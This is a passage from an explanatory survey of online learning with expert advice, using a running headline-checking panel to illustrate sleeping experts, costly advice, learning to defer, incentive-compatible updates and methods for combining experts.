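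That solution is to tell every checker every result. The impossibility proof depends on Ana not getting the results for at least 100 headlines on which the website followed Ben. If she gets them, method A is level with B by headline 600, and she switches to A soon after headline 1,100. Sending the whole panel the verdicts takes the website very little effort, and it restores the ordinary guarantees of Hedge as long as the checkers learn from results no matter whose advice the website followed.

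This condition may fail in two ways. The first is a loss of motivation or attention. A checker who knows that the website never uses her ratings may stop reading the headlines carefully, or skip the list of verdicts. Her skill then depends on the website's choices even though she has access to all the information, and the guarantee again covers only the advice she gave. The block method of Arora and colleagues helps if such effects wear off after a few headlines. If she gives up for good, their negative result applies.

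The other concerns bandit feedback, where only the result of the chosen action is observed. If the website removes a headline, the panel can learn from what follows. But a checker who always recommends warnings would have seen different results if the website had followed her, and might have learned more from them. EXP4's bound is still valid, but it doesn't account for this difference in feedback.

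The promises that dynamic balancing and M-LCB require are also hard to get from people. A website could estimate a typical learning curve from earlier recruits, but if the estimate is too optimistic, the algorithm may drop a slow learner who would have become the best expert. If it is too cautious, the algorithm wastes many headlines on people who will never be good. Smoothing is impossible because Ana can't rate today's headline the way she would have rated it on a random day last spring.

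Fixed share needs only the advice and the losses, and it works whether a checker's skill changes through tiredness, a new subject or practice. If the panel sees every result, it also helps with checkers who learn. Suppose Dev makes many mistakes in his first 500 headlines and is the best checker afterwards. Hedge would keep his weight low for hundreds of headlines because of those early mistakes. Under fixed share he could have the most weight within a few dozen, if the gap in skill is as large as the one between Ana and Ben above. With smaller gaps and noisy losses it would take longer, and with ten changes of leader in 1,000 headlines the bound for 16 checkers is already 208.

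## Advice that is costly, missing or self-interested, 1997 to 2026

The guarantees so far assume that every expert gives advice in every round, for free, and says what they think. People on a panel don't always do this. Dev goes on holiday, Cleo charges for each headline, and Ana has noticed that the website publishes a ranking of its checkers, so she may give the advice she expects to improve her rank instead of her real opinion.

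### Experts who are sometimes silent

Hedge compares total losses, which is misleading when people rate different numbers of headlines. If Ana loses 300 on 1,000 headlines and Ben loses 40 on 100, Ben has the lower total but the higher average loss. Counting each skipped headline as a loss of 0 rewards people for not rating, and counting it as 1 penalizes them even when they are away.

In 1997, Avrim Blum, and separately Freund, Schapire, Yoram Singer and Warmuth, analysed *sleeping experts*, who are awake in some rounds and silent in others. Regret against such an expert counts only the rounds in which the expert spoke:

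$$R(i) = \sum_{t\,:\,i \text{ awake}} (\ell_t - \ell_{t,i}).$$

The aggregator tries to keep this low for every expert at once. If Ana advises only on health headlines and Ben only on crime headlines, the website should do nearly as well as Ana on health and nearly as well as Ben on crime.

Hedge needs only a small change to handle silent experts. The aggregator follows the weighted average of the experts who are awake and assigns its own loss for the round, $\ell_t$, to every silent expert. It can then divide all the weights by the same number without changing anyone's share, so that silent experts keep their weight and an awake expert's weight is multiplied by $e^{\eta(\ell_t - \ell_{t,i})}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell_{t,i}$ is that expert's loss. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, Ana and Ben have equal weight, Ana loses 0.2, Ben loses 0.6, and Cleo is silent. The website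 loses 0.4, so Ana's weight goes up by about 10%, Ben's goes down by about 10%, and Cleo's stays the same.

Each expert's weight is now $e^{\eta R(i)}$, so high regret against an expert would give that expert a very large weight. But the total weight grows by a factor of at most $e^{\eta^2/8}$ per round, by the same argument as for Hedge. No single weight can exceed the total, so $R(i) \le \sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ for every expert at the right learning rate, which is the same bound as Hedge's.

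Under bandit feedback, Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, do the same for EXP4. Their algorithm, *SE-EXP4*, estimates losses as EXP4-IX does, with a small constant $\gamma$ in the denominator, and bases each expert's weight on the estimated regret over that expert's waking rounds. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the regret against every expert is at most

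$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\gamma} + \left(\gamma + \frac{\eta}{2}\right)TK + \ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

provided that $\eta \le 2\gamma$. With the best settings this is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/\delta)}$, as for EXP4-IX with a panel that never sleeps. For 16 checkers, two actions, 1,000 headlines and $\delta$ = 1%, it comes to 290.

That number doesn't shrink for someone who speaks rarely. Against a checker who rated only 200 of the headlines, a limit of 290 is no guarantee. Under full feedback, other algorithms have regret against each expert that grows with the square root of the number of rounds in which the expert gives advice. Nguyen and Mehta prove that this is impossible under bandit feedback for any algorithm whose overall guarantee is close to the best possible. For example, Ana might always be available and good, while a long series of visitors each stay for a short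 stretch. To keep its regret against Ana low, the website can't try out every visitor, so it hardly ever follows some of them. If one of these is better than Ana, the website has too little feedback to detect it, and its regret against that visitor grows in proportion to the length of the visit. The visits in the proof may be as short as about $\sqrt T$ rounds, or 100 headlines out of 10,000. The proof also needs many visitors, so a small website with a fixed staff is in a better position than one that relies on freelancers.

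Sleeping-expert methods are also useful when every expert gives advice in every round. Nguyen and Mehta create a "virtual expert" for each action and each possible stretch of rounds, awake only during that stretch. Two actions and 1,000 rounds require about a million of them. Low regret against all of them means low regret on every stretch, which recovers the known bounds on tracking regret. In another extension, experts state a confidence between 0 and 1, and each round's regret is weighted by that confidence. If the website follows one checker per headline, the bound grows with the square root of the sum of all the stated confidences, so it is half as large for a panel whose average confidence is 0.25 as for one whose confidence is always 1.

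### Buying fewer ratings

*Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) studies an aggregator that may consult only $M$ of its $N$ experts in each round. The paper's example is a set of expensive financial advisers. The aggregator learns the outcome afterwards, so it can score every expert it consulted.

Their algorithm draws one expert with probability proportional to weight and follows that expert's advice. It then draws $M-1$ more at random, all equally likely, and uses their advice only to learn about them. As in EXP4, it divides each observed loss by the probability of having observed it, which for an expert with share $q$ is

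$$q + (1-q)\,\frac{M-1}{N-1}.$$

If the website asks 8 of its 16 checkers, someone with 5% of the weight has a 49% chance of being asked, so a loss of 0.5 counts as about 1.0. Nobody's chance is below 47%. Estimates therefore never become enormous as they can in EXP4, and guarantees that hold with high probability come easily. The expected regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{N}{M}\,T\ln N}.$$

Halving the panel multiplies this by $\sqrt 2$, an increase of 41%. The table shows what that means for 16 checkers.

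| Checkers asked per headline | Regret at most, 1,000 headlines | Headlines needed for an average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 105 | 1,109 |
| 8 | 149 | 2,218 |
| 4 | 211 | 4,436 |
| 1 | 421 | 17,745 |

(The first row is higher than Hedge's 37 because the proof is cruder and the algorithm doesn't need to know $T$.) The last column is the same in every row, about 17,700 ratings, because the average regret depends only on the total number bought. By this measure a half-size panel costs no extra money, but it takes longer. The website needs twice as many headlines to get equally good and makes more bad decisions on the way. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of averaging, because the algorithm follows a single checker and is compared with a single checker. The plain average of 16 people is usually better than that of 8.

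Bandit feedback changes the arithmetic. Kale, in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, splits the experts into fixed groups of $M$, draws a group according to its total weight, and mixes the advice of that group. The basic version has a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\min(K,M)\,N\,T\ln N}{M}},$$

and Kale proves a nearly matching lower bound, besides improving the logarithm. With at least as many consulted experts as actions, halving the panel again costs 41%, as long as the half-panel is still no smaller than $K$. Below that, $\min(K,M)/M$ is 1 and the size of the panel drops out. For four actions, 16 checkers and 1,000 headlines, the bound is 149 if the website asks everyone, 211 if it asks eight, and 298 if it asks four, two or one. A website with four actions that can afford only three checkers per headline might as well, going by this bound, ask one.

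If each observation has a fee $c$, the learner must also decide how many to buy. After $B$ observations, the error per round is of order $1/\sqrt B$, so over $T$ rounds the errors total about $T/\sqrt B$ and the fees total $cB$. The two balance when $B$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) builds on a 2014 lower bound by Seldin and colleagues, which shows that fees and errors together must grow at least like $(cK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ against an adversary when there are $K$ actions.

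Results are similar under a fixed budget. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which of several language models should answer each prompt when a person or a stronger model can judge the answers only $m$ times. If each judgment covers all the models' answers, the average regret is of order $d/\sqrt m$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a prompt. This is within a factor of about $\sqrt d$ of the best possible. If a judgment covers only the answer that the user received, the regret is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of models. At regular intervals, the algorithm requests a judgment on whichever past prompt would be most informative. Wei and colleagues tested it on a collection of prompts with judgments from GPT-4 rather than people.

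### When to ask a person at all

A website could ask for another opinion only when the ones it already has leave it unsure. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, by Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, presents such a method for medical screening, where new cases keep arriving and nobody reveals the right answer afterwards. The method ranks the experts by estimated accuracy and asks the top two. From their answers it calculates the probability that the leading answer is right, and it asks more experts, one at a time, until that probability reaches a chosen threshold.

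Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the first two checkers are each right 80% of the time. If both say "altered", they are right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and the website stops. If they disagree, each answer has probability 0.5. A third checker who is right 70% of the time raises the probability of the answer they support to only 0.7, so the website asks a fourth. This calculation treats the checkers' errors as independent, which tends to make the website too confident when the checkers make the same mistakes. The method estimates accuracies from how well the experts agree, and has no regret bound.

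The method needed up to 50% fewer queries than a version with a fixed number of experts, at about the same accuracy. Bary and colleagues used three datasets. In the only medical one, which consists of brain tumour images, six neural networks stood in for doctors. In the other two, people from an online marketplace labelled the data. 110 of them judged the sentiment of 291 tweets about the weather, and 44 sorted 700 music clips by genre. Most had labelled only a small part of the data, and when someone had no answer for a case, the method passed it to the next person.

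#### Busy experts

In *learning to defer*, a system either answers a query itself or passes it to an expert. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model backed by human experts, where deferred queries may have to wait in a queue. Each answer from the model comes with one of $J$ confidence levels, but the system doesn't know how often the model is right at each level. It learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the query, and only after an expert has dealt with it.

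When the accuracies are known, the best policy defers a query if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from a consultation, including the extra waiting it causes for later queries. In the experiments, an error adds 1 to the loss, a consultation adds 0.25, and each query in the queue adds 0.03 per round. If the experts answered every query immediately, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. But the experts could finish a query in only 35% of rounds, which lowers the threshold to at most 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows.

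Their algorithm, *KL-PBD*, applies this policy to a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy. Otherwise a few lucky answers at some level could lead the system to stop deferring there, and it would get no more evidence to correct the mistake. Its regret against the best policy is at most of order $\sqrt{JT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If every accuracy is at least $g$ away from the thresholds, the regret is only of order $J \ln T/g$. Both rates are close to the best possible.

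The tests used school and competition mathematics problems and medical exam questions. A Qwen model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. This measure overstated accuracy on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On those questions, a policy that treated the share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best variant of KL-PBD. The tests used an answer key in place of human experts. The theoretical model assumes that experts are always right, but the people who judged headlines for Abels and colleagues did barely better than guessing.

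#### Correcting an expert's answer

Suppose a system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. A human forecaster predicts every change in temperature perfectly but is always 3 degrees too warm. Used unchanged, the human's forecast has a squared error of 9, so it isn't worth paying for. Subtracting 3 degrees reduces the error to 0, which makes the forecast worth any fee up to 4 in the same units.

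Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, build this into the decision to consult. The system has its own prediction $h$ and decides in each round whether to buy one expert's answer $a$. Before it sees the answer it fixes a correction $\Delta$, and its final prediction is

$$a + \Delta(a - h).$$

In the experiments, $\Delta$ is a cubic polynomial. An expert's early results look worse than they should because the system is still learning how to correct them. The algorithm bounds the total error this causes and allows for it when estimating whether the expert is worth the fee.

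Its regret is of order $\sqrt T \ln(T+1)$ compared with an ideal system that knows the best correction for every expert. The proof assumes that the outcome becomes known in every round, that buying an answer doesn't affect the outcome, that errors are bounded, and that the best corrections and the errors remaining after them follow fixed linear models. Experts can come and go, as in an earlier method, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), whose training loss leaves out absent experts.

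On four streams of data, the method's total costs were 2% to 7% lower than those of the best of seven methods that adopt answers unchanged. One stream was synthetic, and the other three contained real temperatures from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. When the researchers raised the fee on one stream to 50 times its starting value, the share of rounds with a purchase fell from 96% to 0.1%. The experts were simulated sensors and trained models, which have stable biases and don't react to how their answers are used. But a human checker who learns that the website always lowers her ratings by 0.2 may start to rate everything 0.2 higher.

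### Experts who want influence

Experts can have a financial reason to want more weight. FiveThirtyEight used to rate pollsters publicly and give those with better records more weight in its election forecasts, so a low rating could lose a pollster business. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses this example to motivate a model in which each expert has a private belief, can report any number, and wants to maximize their expected weight after the round.

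If the website scores ratings by their distance from the truth, it encourages raters to exaggerate. Suppose Ana thinks a headline has a 49% chance of being real, and the update multiplies her weight by 1 minus half her loss. If she reports 0.49, she expects to keep 0.750 of her weight. If she reports 0, she expects to keep 0.755. Her expected loss changes linearly with the number she reports, so either 0 or 1 is always her best report. Ben is certain that the headline is real and reports 1. If Ana reports 0.49, the average is 0.745 and the website calls the headline real. If she reports 0, the average is 0.5 and the website has a tie.

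Weighted majority keeps its guarantee relative to the ratings the experts report, but its loss can be twice as large a multiple of the loss they would have had by reporting what they believed. When the forger attacks a deterministic vote, with Ana always reporting 0 and Ben always reporting 1, the website is wrong on all 1,000 headlines, and the better of the two experts has at most 500 wrong reports. But if that expert was close to 50% sure each time a report was wrong and completely sure otherwise, reporting those beliefs honestly would have given a loss of about 250. The website's loss is about four times that, compared with the factor of two for honest experts.

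The solution is a *proper* loss, under which people minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. The squared loss is proper, but the distance loss isn't. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that experts who want a high weight have no reason to lie if and only if the update is based on a proper score. This holds even if a group of experts colludes to raise its combined weight. A website can therefore give its checkers a reason to be honest by updating their weights with the squared loss.

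A method that gives experts a reason to be honest has weaker guarantees if its own performance is still measured by the distance loss. In long games, the best deterministic method in the paper may lose up to 3.41 times as much as the best expert, and the best randomised one up to 2.62 times. Under mild conditions, no method can make its average regret against the experts' true beliefs shrink to zero for this loss, even if it tolerates lies.

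#### Shares instead of weights

Experts may care about their share of the total weight rather than the weight itself, because doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) make this assumption in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*. Under it, experts can gain by manipulating their reports even with the squared loss.

Suppose Ana is one of 16 checkers with equal weights. She thinks a headline is equally likely to be real or altered, and the other 15 all report 0. The website multiplies each checker's weight by 1 minus half the squared loss.

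| Ana's report | Her share if the headline is real | Her share if it is altered | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 10.4% | 5.5% | 7.98% |
| 0.64 | 11.1% | 5.0% | 8.06% |

If the headline is real, all her colleagues lose half their weight, so whatever weight Ana keeps is a larger share of the total. Her accuracy counts for more in that case, and she gains by shifting her rating towards "real". The gain is tiny, and at the learning rate of 0.149 recommended for 1,000 headlines she would report only 0.53. Still, she has to think about her colleagues' ratings and the website's formula when she should be thinking about the headline.

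Freeman and colleagues found a remedy in *wagering mechanisms*, in which people bet on their own forecasts. Their *weighted-score update* treats the shares as money. Everyone stakes a fraction $\eta$ of their share, and the stakes go back to the group according to accuracy:

$$p_{t+1,i} = p_{t,i}\Big(1 - \eta\Big(\ell_{t,i} - \sum_j p_{t,j}\,\ell_{t,j}\Big)\Big).$$

An expert's share rises when she does better than the weighted average and falls when she does worse. The shares always add up to 1, so they don't need to be normalized. Ana's new share is a linear function of her own loss, so with any proper loss she does best by reporting her belief. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or about 105 for 16 checkers and 1,000 headlines. This bound is of the same order as Hedge's, but the method gives up the constant regret that Vovk's algorithm achieves under the squared loss.

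Keeping experts honest seems to increase regret more under bandit feedback, where the website can consult only one expert per round. Freeman and colleagues add uniform exploration to their update for this case, and their regret bound then grows like $T^{2/3}$. For 16 checkers and a million headlines, the bound is about 178,000, compared with 9,400 for EXP3. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on this algorithm's regret. It also shows that, within a broad class of update rules, only those that amount to a wagering mechanism are truthful.

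The tests used forecasts of American football games from a contest on FiveThirtyEight. With all forecasts available, the truthful update had almost the same regret as ordinary multiplicative weights, and Hedge did better than both. The bandit version did only slightly worse than EXP3 and far better than its regret bound suggests. Because the contestants had made their forecasts for the contest and its public leaderboard, the tests show that the update aggregates well, but not whether it makes people more honest. Missing advice was also common. Of the 15,702 people who took part in the 2018–2019 season, the researchers could use only the 302 who had forecast every game.

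The update protects only against experts who think one round ahead. An expert who plans further can still gain a little by misreporting. Freeman and colleagues describe a rule, ELF-X, that stops this. After each event it holds a lottery that more accurate experts are more likely to win, and then it follows whoever has won the most lotteries. They couldn't prove that its regret per round shrinks to zero, and it did worse than the simpler update in the tests, especially with many experts. They recommend the simpler update even when experts plan ahead.

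#### Crowd workers

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the idea to people whose feedback trains a language model. In their main example, users of a navigation app say which of two AI-written traffic reports is more likely to be correct. The platform takes a weighted average of these opinions, trains the model on the result, and later learns the truth from road sensors. People may misreport their opinions to gain long-term influence or pay.

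Hao and Duan prove that two common methods have regret proportional to $T$ in this setting. One estimates each worker's reliability from agreement with the others, and the other takes the median. The median gives people little reason to lie but can ignore a good expert. If Ana always reports the truth and Ben and Cleo always answer 0.5, the median is always 0.5. Hao and Duan's mechanism uses no payments and adjusts the weights by accuracy once the truth is known. They prove that the workers report honestly and that the regret is of order $\sqrt T$, even if only one worker answers in each round. The mechanism tolerates limited error in the recorded truth, and it did better than the older methods in their experiments fine-tuning language models on real-world data. It requires that the truth eventually become known, which holds for traffic jams but may not hold for matters of taste.

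All these experts want influence for its own sake. A checker might instead care about one decision, such as how a headline about a friend is rated. They can rate honestly for months to build up weight, then use it on a single false rating. A proper loss doesn't prevent this, because the checker cares more about that headline than about the lost weight. Hedge's bound still limits the total damage, but the false rating may decide the outcome for that headline.

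## Learning to combine experts instead of picking one, 2020 to 2025

Suppose Ana judges 70% of headlines correctly, Ben and Cleo each judge 65% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of the three is right whenever at least two of them are.

| Who is right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.2958 |
| Ana and one of the others | 0.70 × 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.3185 |
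| Ben and Cleo, but not Ana | 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.1268 |
| **The majority** | **0.741** |

Over 10,000 headlines, Ana makes about 3,000 mistakes and the majority vote makes about 2,590. Hedge guarantees a low regret against Ana, at most 74, but an aggregator that only matches her still makes about 410 more mistakes than the majority vote. To do better, it needs a benchmark that includes combinations of experts.

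### Why exponential weights settle on one expert

At the recommended learning rate for 10,000 headlines, about 0.03, Ana gains weight relative to Ben and Cleo because she loses 0.05 less per headline. On average, she has more weight than the other two together after about 470 headlines, and about 98% of the total after 3,000. If the website takes a weighted vote, its accuracy starts at 74% and falls to 70% once Ana can outvote the others. If it follows one checker chosen at random in proportion to weight, its accuracy rises from 67% to at most 70%.

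Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, saw the same thing in 100 simulated runs with 32 experts each. EXP4-IX tended to concentrate its weights on a single expert, usually a good one, and gave almost no weight to experts who were worse than random. This is what the algorithm should do if the aim is to match the best expert.

### The best weights for independent experts

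Suppose Ana says "real" and Ben and Cleo say "altered". If the headline is real, the probability of these answers is 0.70 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.086. If it is altered, the probability is 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.127. Therefore, when real and altered headlines are equally common, the website should side with Ben and Cleo.

The general rule compares two such products. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so an expert with accuracy $p_i$ gets a vote of weight

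$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

These are the *log-odds weights*. Ana's is 0.85 and the others' are 0.62 each, so any two checkers outvote the third, and the best rule for this panel is a simple majority vote. If Ana were right more than 77.5% of the time, her weight would exceed the other two combined, and the website should follow her alone. An expert who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

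The rule dates from the early 1980s. In *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, Bonald and Combes (2018) prove it for panels whose members sometimes skip a case, and show how to learn the weights without knowing the correct answers. Two independent checkers who are right 70% and 65% of the time agree on 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56% of headlines, so the accuracy of a panel's members can be estimated from how often they agree with each other.

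Regret here compares the algorithm with a weighted vote that uses the true accuracies. It stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, because the two votes give the same verdict once the estimates are close enough. A fixed limit is much better than regret of order $\sqrt T$, but the proof assumes constant skill and independent mistakes. It also requires the average error rate of $N$ experts to be below $1/2 - 1/N$. That is 40% for ten experts but only 17% for three, so the proof doesn't cover Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose average is 33%. In simulations with ten labellers and an average error rate of 31%, the algorithm made fewer than two extra mistakes. It beat the plain majority vote on four of six crowdsourced datasets, tied on one and lost on one.

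### When experts make the same mistakes

Log-odds weights depend only on each expert's accuracy, so they don't change when the experts start copying each other. If Cleo always repeats Ben's verdict, the majority vote is Ben's verdict, and its accuracy falls from 74.1% to 65%. If Cleo copies Ben on a fraction $\rho$ of headlines and judges the rest independently, the accuracy is $0.741 - 0.091\rho$. At $\rho = 0.45$ the vote is no better than Ana alone.

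For ratings instead of verdicts, Abels and colleagues work out how much averaging helps. If each of $N$ experts has an average squared error of $a$, and the errors of any two have an average product of $c$, the plain average has a squared error of

$$\frac{a-c}{N} + c.$$

Adding experts shrinks only the first term. The table uses $a = 0.2$, slightly better than the 0.25 a checker would get by always answering 0.5.

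| Shared error $c$ | 1 checker | 3 checkers | 36 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.103 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

With a shared error of 0.1, using twelve times as many checkers reduces the error by less than a quarter. A panel can do better if its members don't all share the same error. If the 36 checkers form two groups of 18, with a shared error of 0.1 within each group and none between the groups, their average has an error of 0.053. It helps to hire people whose mistakes differ, even if they are no more accurate.

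### What a stronger benchmark costs

Hedge can compete with combinations of experts if it treats each combination as an expert. For example, sixteen checkers can form 65,535 committees that decide by majority vote. Running Hedge on all of them gives a guarantee relative to the best committee, however correlated the checkers are.

For 1,000 headlines, the regret bound rises from 37 to 74. So by the guarantees, the committees are worth including only if the best one beats the best single checker by at least 0.037 per headline. The difference between the two bounds grows with $\sqrt T$, while the benefit grows with $T$:

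| Advantage of the best committee, per headline | Headlines before the guarantee covers the cost |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 870 |
| 0.02 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 13,900 |

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, there are only seven committees. Over 10,000 headlines the bound rises from 74 to 99, a small increase compared with the 410 mistakes avoided. If the website sees only the result of its own choice and uses EXP4 with two actions, the bound for 16 checkers and 1,000 headlines rises from 105 to 211. A panel of 36 has 69 billion committees, too many to store a weight for each. The methods below learn one number per expert instead, but they need extra assumptions.

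### EXP4.P+CON: asking experts how sure they are

Ana may know a lot about health and little about crime. If she can say how confident she is about each headline, the aggregator doesn't have to infer her strengths from her record. Axel Abels, the first author of the headline study, developed a series of methods with Tom Lenaerts, Vito Trianni and Ann Nowé. The first method uses stated confidence.

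*How Expert Confidence Can Improve Collective Decision-Making in Contextual Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2020) extends EXP4.P by having each expert state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 in each piece of advice, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The extended method, *EXP4.P+CON*, multiplies the expert's learned weight by $c/(1-c)$ before averaging the advice. The logarithm of this factor is the log-odds weight, so if an expert's confidence equals their accuracy, the method starts with an estimate of their skill and then adjusts it.

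The factor grows quickly as confidence approaches 1, from 2.3 at a confidence of 0.7 to 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Suppose the three checkers have equal learned weights.

| | Accuracy | Honest confidence | Share of weight | Confidence if Ben exaggerates | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.70 | 39% | 0.70 | 2% |
| Ben | 0.65 | 0.65 | 31% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Cleo | 0.65 | 0.65 | 31% | 0.65 | 2% |

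The learned weights would have to favour Ana by a factor of 42 to bring her level with Ben. If Ben exaggerates by the same amount every time, the weights can eventually correct for it. If he is overconfident only about crime, a single weight can't, because lowering it also reduces his influence on subjects he knows well.

The alternative in the tests was a *confidence-weighted vote*, which weights each expert by the log-odds of their stated confidence and never adjusts the weights based on results. Ben's weight would be 4.6, against 1.5 for Ana and Cleo together, so his vote would decide every headline.

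Abels and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, using computer programs as experts. Each program had been trained on 100 examples from a quarter of the problem. Using the experts' stated confidence in each piece of advice improved both methods when there were 32 experts and two actions, but neither method did much better than the best expert when there were two experts and 32 actions. Adding noise to the stated confidence made both methods worse, especially the vote.

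In the simulation, higher noise levels pull the experts' reported confidence towards 0.5 on average. An expert whose true confidence is 0.8 reports 0.75 on average at a noise level of 0.1, and 0.6 at a level of 1. The paper says that people tend to overestimate their confidence, so the simulations leave out overconfidence, the most likely error with a human panel. The paper also gives no regret bound for the method.

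### MetaCMAB: advice as data

A different approach is to predict the result of each action from the advice, as a statistician would. *MetaCMAB* treats the experts' ratings of an action as that action's context in a contextual bandit problem, and an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm does the rest. Each expert rates every action. In the main version, a round goes like this:

1. *Fit.* The algorithm runs a regression on all past rounds. It finds the weights $\theta$ that best predict the reward (1 minus the loss) of the actions it took from the ratings those actions received, with a small penalty on large weights.
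2. *Predict.* It multiplies today's ratings by these weights to get an expected reward for each action.
3. *Explore.* It calculates how uncertain each prediction is. If any uncertainty is above a threshold, it takes the action with the highest uncertainty.
4. *Decide.* Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The uncertainty is higher when the experts disagree in a way they haven't before. If $f$ is the list of ratings for an action, its variance is $f^\top V^{-1} f$, where the matrix $V$ collects the products of past ratings. Suppose Ana and Ben have both given a rating of 0.7 to the chosen action in 100 rounds, and the penalty is 1. If they both say 0.7 again, the variance is 0.01. If Ana says 0.9 and Ben says 0.1, it is 0.33, because the algorithm has no data on which of them is right when they disagree. It therefore tries that action to collect some.

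#### Negative weights

The weights can be negative, so a checker who is usually wrong is still useful because their advice can be counted in reverse. EXP4-IX can do something similar if the panel includes a reversed copy of every expert. In the simulations, adding these copies helped when some experts were bad but slowed learning when none were.

Correlated errors can also give a competent checker a negative weight. Suppose Ana's ratings have an average squared error of 0.04 and Ben's 0.09, and the average product of their errors is 0.05. Among weights that add up to 1, the best are 4/3 for Ana and −1/3 for Ben. If Ana says 0.6 and Ben says 0.9, the combination is 0.5. Whatever misled Ana probably misled Ben more, so his higher rating suggests that hers is too high. The average squared error falls to 0.037, which is less than Ana's. Neither following a single expert nor voting with log-odds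 weights can produce this combination.

#### Guarantee and simulations

For the main version, the regret against the best possible decisions is of order

$$\sqrt{NT\ln K} + \varepsilon\sqrt N\,T,$$

leaving out further logarithmic factors. For EXP4-IX, Abels and colleagues give $\sqrt{KT\ln N} + \zeta T$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that the best weighted combination makes on any action in any round, and $\zeta$ is the same for the best single expert. The first terms are the cost of learning. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, they are:

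| Experts | Actions | EXP4-IX | MetaCMAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 53 | 53 |
| 16 | 2 | 74 | 105 |
| 128 | 2 | 99 | 298 |
| 4 | 128 | 421 | 139 |

MetaCMAB's regret grows with the square root of the number of experts, while EXP4-IX's hardly grows as experts are added. MetaCMAB has lower regret when there are many actions and few experts.

The second terms keep growing in proportion to $T$. The best combination is at least as accurate as the best expert, so $\varepsilon$ is never larger than $\zeta$, but MetaCMAB's bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt N$. With 16 checkers, MetaCMAB's guarantee is better in the long run only if the best combination's largest error is less than a quarter of the best checker's, and with 36 checkers, less than a sixth. The theory therefore doesn't establish that combining is better, and the case for it comes from experiments.

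The simulations covered 4 to 128 experts, 4 to 128 actions and 10 to 10,000 rounds. MetaCMAB did better than the other methods even in 10-round games, and on average it overtook the best expert after about 100 rounds. EXP4-IX performed about halfway between random choice and MetaCMAB. The plain average was competitive when every expert was better than random. The researchers also split the experts into two camps and raised the correlation inside each camp from 0.1 to 0.9. MetaCMAB and the average got worse, while EXP4-IX improved slightly because experts who agree are easier to learn about.

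In one of the two types of simulation, each expert's rating was a weighted sum of the true value and random noise, which is the kind of relationship a regression can learn. People's ratings may not have such a simple structure. However, MetaCMAB beat the best individual on two of three sets of crowdsourced judgments, and the plain average was slightly better on the third.

MetaCMAB doesn't need experts to state their confidence. *Collective Decision-Making as a Contextual Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, an earlier paper by Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, compared it with the two methods that do. When the simulated experts reported their confidence accurately, MetaCMAB did about as well as the confidence-weighted vote. As the reports became noisier, its performance stayed the same while the other two methods did worse.

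### ExpertiseTree: different weights for different cases

MetaCMAB uses the same weights for every headline, so it can't give Ana more weight on health and Ben more weight on crime. A website could run a separate copy for every topic, but its operators may not know which features of a headline matter. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns from the data which features matter.

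*ExpertiseTree* starts with one copy of MetaCMAB for all cases. For each recorded feature, such as the topic or the gender of the person in the headline, it tries a few ways to divide the cases into two groups. For each division, it trains one copy per group on the past rounds and estimates the average reward each would have earned, dividing every observed reward by the probability of the action taken, as in EXP4. If any pair has a higher estimated reward than the single copy, it keeps the best division and then looks for further divisions within each group. The full version rebuilds the whole tree as data come in. An *incremental* version needs less computation but never reverses a division.

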